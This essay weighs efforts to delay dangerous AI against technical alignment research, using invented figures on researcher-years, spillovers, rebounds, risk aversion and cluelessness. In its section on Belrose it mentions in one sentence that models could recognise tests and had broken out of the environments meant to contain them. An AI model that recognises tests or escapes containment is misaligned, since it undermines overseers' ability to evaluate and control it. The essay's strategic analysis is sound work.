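The numbers below are invented. With *r* at 1,000 and *T* at four years, the researcher adds four researcher-years, and she cancels that contribution if her work brings dangerous AI forward by 0.004 years, or about a day and a half. A net delay of the same length adds as many researcher-years as she does. In the table, each attempt at delay aims for two weeks, but only half of that would last, and a rebound would lose two weeks.

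| One person's work over four years | Change in researcher-years |
|---|---|
| Research with no spillover | +4 |
| Research that brings dangerous AI forward by a day | +1.3 |
| Research that brings it forward by a week | −15 |
| Attempt at delay with a 10% chance of rebound | +13 |
| Attempt at delay with a 30% chance of rebound | +2 |
| Attempt at delay with a 50% chance of rebound | −10 |

The attempt to buy time does good on average if the chance of a rebound is below a third, but it does more good on average than harmless research only if that chance is below about 26%.

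Anything that changes the date affects everyone in the field, so a larger field makes delay more valuable and spillovers and rebounds more harmful. If the field doubled to 2,000 people, each day of delay would be worth twice as much, and a spillover that brought the date forward by about 18 hours would cancel one researcher's work.

A lot therefore depends on how easily one person can move the arrival of dangerous AI by a day and a half. On Linch's guess of 30,000 capabilities workers, the average one brings it forward by about 70 minutes in four years. An alignment researcher would have to speed AI up 30 times as much to cancel her own work, and a time-buyer would have to slow it down 30 times as much to match her. Someone who thinks few people have that much influence should doubt both that ordinary alignment research does net harm and that ordinary attempts to buy time beat research. It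 would be odd to believe that small campaigns can delay AI by months while research spillovers are negligible, or the reverse, without a reason to think that influence works mainly in one direction.

A few people may have had that much influence. Christiano guessed that he sped AI up by 0.3% over four years, or 4.4 days. In this example, that would cancel the work of three average researchers. Habryka's estimates for RLHF are consistent with a speed-up of eight weeks, which would cancel the work of 38. An exceptional researcher could still make up for this, since someone who does as much as 50 average researchers would break even at a speed-up of 73 days.

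### What the expression leaves out

The expression counts all hours of research equally, regardless of quality. If the time gained or lost is end time, each year of which is worth five ordinary years, and the researcher's own four years are ordinary, a spillover of seven hours is enough to cancel out her work.

It also leaves out background risk, the risk from everything other than dangerous AI. This risk makes delay less valuable, because people are exposed to it for longer before dangerous AI arrives. It also makes spillovers less harmful, because if dangerous AI comes a week sooner, that exposure is a week shorter. If background risk were high enough, delay would do net harm and spillovers would do net good.

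A more serious omission is who the developer is. A campaign that slows only the careful companies could add 13 researcher-years and still make catastrophe more likely, because the careless company that overtakes them may not use the research. Spillovers can also change the order of the race. A published method helps followers catch up, while one that the leading company keeps private may lengthen its lead.

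### When each makes the other more valuable

Total research is the number of researchers multiplied by the time they have, so it is zero if either is zero. A ten-year pause in which nobody studies alignment adds no alignment research, and a thousand researchers achieve little if dangerous AI arrives next week.

Suppose 1,000 researchers with four years left could gain 250 colleagues, one more year, or both. Either would raise the total from 4,000 researcher-years to 5,000, and both together would raise it to 6,250. If making AI safe takes 6,000, only both together are enough. If it takes 4,800, either is enough and the other adds nothing. More researchers and more time are therefore complements when the field is far from finishing and substitutes when it is close.

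This is a reason for a large funder or a government to support both. It matters much less to one person choosing a career, because one extra researcher adds only one researcher-year to the thousand that everyone else does in an extra year.

The two kinds of work also help each other in ways the product leaves out. Carlsmith notes that technical work can strengthen the case for restraint, for instance by showing that a danger is real. Engineers could also make an agreement easier to check by building chips that reveal their location or by metering the computing power used to run models. Restraint can help technical work too, because a company that drops out of the race can put more of its staff and chips into safety research and publish the results for the companies still in it.

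### Going by expected effect alone

A risk-neutral person chooses the option with the highest expected effect, regardless of its variance. In the earlier invented example, buying time had an expected effect of 1 and research 0.95, so she would buy time even if its variance were ten times as large. The usual defence of risk neutrality is that when many people make separate bets, their good and bad luck largely cancels out, so the group achieves most if each person takes the bet with the highest expected effect. This defence is weaker if their bets tend to fail together, as they may when everyone lobbies the same government.

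The main objection is that tiny chances of enormous benefits can dominate the calculation. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor with $1,000 to give. She could fund a health charity that will probably do some good, or efforts to prevent human extinction, where her money has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference. If she values humanity's future highly enough, expected value favours the second option, although her donation would almost certainly achieve nothing. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that it isn't rational for an altruist to follow expected value in such cases.

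Ignoring tiny probabilities also causes problems. In Evie's case, the chance that her own donation matters is tiny, but the chance of extinction may be quite large. If 100,000 people each have a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, together they have a chance of nearly 10%, which they lose if each decides that her own chance is too small to act on. In any case, a 1% chance of a breakthrough from a career in alignment is much larger than the chance that Evie's donation matters. The objection is stronger against someone who defends pursuing a very unlikely treaty or discovery because it might save trillions of future people.

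### Wanting to make a difference

Many people who dislike risky altruism dislike the risk that they will personally achieve nothing or do harm. Someone can dislike that risk without minding risk to the world, and the two aversions can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that without further effort the future is worth 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard. A laboratory project would add 5 in either case. A campaign for delay would add 20 if alignment is hard but subtract 10 if it is easy, because the delay would be unnecessary.

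| | Alignment easy | Alignment hard | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference the project makes | +5 | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference the campaign makes | −10 | +20 | 5 | 15 |
| World after the project | 105 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| World after the campaign | 90 | 20 | 55 | 35 |

The campaign has a 50% chance of doing harm, and its impact varies much more than the project's. Yet it narrows the range of outcomes for the world, because it helps most where things would otherwise go worst. In this way it is like insurance, which usually loses the buyer money but pays out after a fire. Someone who wants to be sure of doing some good should choose the project, but the campaign is the better choice for protecting the world from the worst outcome.

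Whether buying time is riskier for the world than technical alignment research therefore depends on the circumstances in which the work succeeds or fails, not only on how much its impact varies. A campaign that backfires mainly when alignment is hard, for example by handing the lead to a reckless developer, would widen the range of outcomes for the world as well as the range of its own impact.

Greaves and colleagues, then philosophers at Oxford University, argue that people who avoid risk in their own impact aren't acting purely out of concern for the world. In a version of one of their examples, a coin toss will leave the world with 10 units of value if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One option adds 10 either way, leaving 20 or 10. Another adds nothing after heads and 30 after tails, leaving 10 or 30. The second is better for the world, since it offers an even chance of 10 or 30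 instead of 10 or 20. But someone who values her own impact by its square root, a standard way to represent aversion to risk, will choose the first, because its expected score is √10, about 3.2, while the second's is half of √30, about 2.7.

Groups of such people can also do less good than they could. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo can each pick a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If they both pick the risky kind, exactly one project will succeed, so they are certain to save four lives. But each may prefer the safe project because he dislikes the thought of saving nobody. If the harm from each safe project is equivalent to losing half a life, together they then do good worth only three lives.

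Two campaign groups that each befriend a different political party are in much the same position. After the next election, one of them will probably have wasted its time, but between them they will know somebody in government. If each group instead splits its effort evenly between the parties, it is surer of having some influence, but the groups' combined influence may be smaller if politicians listen mainly to people they know well.

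The authors don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. It may come from a wish to lead a meaningful life. But they doubt that this desire makes sense for someone who hopes to find that meaning in helping others, because actually helping others would seem more meaningful.

### Not wanting to do harm

An aversion to doing harm is easier to defend, because many moral views treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Greaves and colleagues report that most philosophers think he should shoot, but that those who don't judge acts by their consequences alone usually see very strong reasons against it. A campaigner might likewise feel worse about having inspired a reckless AI company than a researcher would about years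 of failed experiments.

This attitude favours harmless research over a risky campaign, but it also counts against research that might make AI more capable. The objection is that if a campaign would probably prevent far more harm than it might cause, a person who declines to take part avoids being responsible for any harm it causes but leaves everyone else in more danger.

Aversion to risk in one's own impact also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is often unclear. Someone who already works on the laboratory project in the table would see moving to the campaign as a gamble that gains or loses 15, while someone already on the campaign would see moving to the laboratory as the gamble. Two people with the same beliefs and the same dislike of risk could therefore each refuse to switch to the other's job.

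### When nobody can estimate the sign

The examples so far have involved known odds. Greaves and colleagues find a similar problem with avoiding unknown odds, as people do when they prefer drawing from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls to drawing from one whose mix nobody knows. If two people bet on opposite colours and the same ball decides both bets, exactly one of them wins, whatever the mix. If bets on the unknown urn pay slightly more, the two win more in total by using it, though each may prefer the 50-50 urn.

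DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that, counting all consequences, nobody has good reason to think one action better for the world than another. The argument has three premises. First, to prefer an action on these grounds, you need reason to believe that an ideal reasoner who could weigh every consequence would expect it to do more good. Second, you have no such reason if you understand the consequences too vaguely. Third, people do understand them too vaguely, because they can describe the distant future only in broad terms and have probably failed to think of many things that matter.

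In the combined expression, if the chance of a rebound could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 45%, the two-week attempt changes total research by between +8 and −7 researcher-years. If a research project could bring dangerous AI forward by up to a week, the project changes the total by between +4 and −15. A risk-neutral person would choose a number within each range and compare the results. DiGiovanni thinks that any such choice is arbitrary and that, if each option comes out ahead on some reasonable estimates, neither is better.

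DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore the effects nobody has thought of by assuming they are as likely to be good as bad, because not knowing whether these effects will do more good or harm is different from knowing that they balance. When people discover an unexpected downside to a plan, they should also revise their guess about the downsides they haven't discovered yet. The dispute over buying time has revealed several such downsides, including overhangs and warnings that inspired new AI companies.

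The main objection is that the argument seems to rule out too much, since people routinely make sensible decisions without foreseeing every consequence. *The Train to Arbitraryland* argues that it is unclear when to stop trusting a best guess and suspend judgment. DiGiovanni would suspend judgment when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. On this view, people can usually trust their best guesses in everyday decisions, because they understand how things work and have a record of success in similar cases. They have no such understanding or record for the long-run effects of superintelligence.

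That answer gives a principle but no measurement, and reasonable people will draw the line in different places. Researchers can study whether a test will catch a deceptive model before its release, but they may not be able to study whether catching it makes the next million years go better. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive the next few decades therefore faces fewer unknowns than someone who weighs the whole future. DiGiovanni also accepts that people who can't compare total consequences may still act on honesty, compassion and other values.

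A different rule is to compare only the worst cases. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* applies this rule to a pause and finds a tie. Without a pause, a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone notices the fault. With one, reckless developers might build such a system anyway, while everyone else's unreleased work accumulates and then comes out all at once. The essay suggests that asking how much people could do to make each worst case less bad would give some direction, though it doesn't claim to break the tie. The rule's weakness is that it ignores probability. If extinction is possible with or without a pause, the rule treats a 1% chance and a 50% chance alike.

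Another cautious option is to save money and effort until the situation is clearer. DiGiovanni mentions that a person might justify this without arbitrary guesses. But if dangerous AI is four years away, waiting one year uses up a quarter of the remaining time. If people are clueless about the total consequences of buying time, they are also clueless about those of alignment research, so cluelessness is no reason to think buying time is riskier.

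### How to divide the effort

Yudkowsky and Soares would put almost everything into restraint. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that both men believe "humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". If they are right, adding a year or a thousand researchers to today's alignment research would be worth almost nothing, but a delay would still be valuable because people could use it to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, so his view may be less absolute than that statement.

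Many people think an international ban is hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Carlsmith thinks an effort on that scale could well be enough. But the Allies faced an enemy that was already attacking them, and governments may not see AI that way until it has done a lot of damage.

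Belrose opposed lobbying for a moratorium, arguing that governments probably could not set up a global pause that did what its supporters wanted, and that even if they could, the powers needed to enforce it would create too great a risk of permanent tyranny. To answer Belrose, a campaigner has to show both that a pause is achievable and that it would be safe to enforce.

Belrose also argued that people should judge lobbying by the pause governments would actually adopt, which may be very different from the one campaigners ask for. Officials might require approval for safety research, companies might exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and when to resume might become a culture-war issue. For the same reason, *k*, *q* and *b* in the combined expression should describe the likely law rather than the ideal one.

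Belrose's optimism about alignment also made a pause look less necessary. Developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do to a child's brain, yet most children grow up to be reasonably kind. But developers can read every number in a network without understanding it, and by 2026 models could often recognise tests and had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. This evidence makes the optimism harder to share than it was in 2023, though it does not address the worry about tyranny. Belrose's objections to a moratorium also don't count against testing one company's model before release, which is another way to buy time.

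Carlsmith wants serious effort on both technical safety work and restraint. He thinks technical work could make a real difference with or without much restraint, and that relying entirely on a ban makes sense only for someone highly confident that humanity can't survive without a ban that lasts decades. He also wants advocates of restraint to be ready to change their minds about particular measures if the downsides turn out to be too great, even if some risk from AI remains.

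He judges work by how much good a little more effort would do, which can be a lot even when success is unlikely. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2%, and the treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 30 percentage points. The campaign would lower the risk by 0.3 points. Suppose also that a research project would raise the chance of finding a good oversight method from 60% to 61%, and the method would cut the risk by 10 points. The project would lower the risk by 0.1 points, so the campaign is the better use of effort, though it will almost certainly fail. But if a second campaign would add only 0.1 percentage points to the treaty's chances, it would lower the risk by 0.03 points, and the next people would do more good by working on the research.

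The best division may also change as AI systems take over more of the research. Carlsmith thinks large amounts of AI labour are probably harder to use on restraint than on research, because restraint depends so heavily on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. If agents can run alignment experiments for a few dollars an hour, another person running experiments adds little, but another who can negotiate between governments may add as much as before. Researchers who can tell whether the agents' results are trustworthy would also remain valuable.
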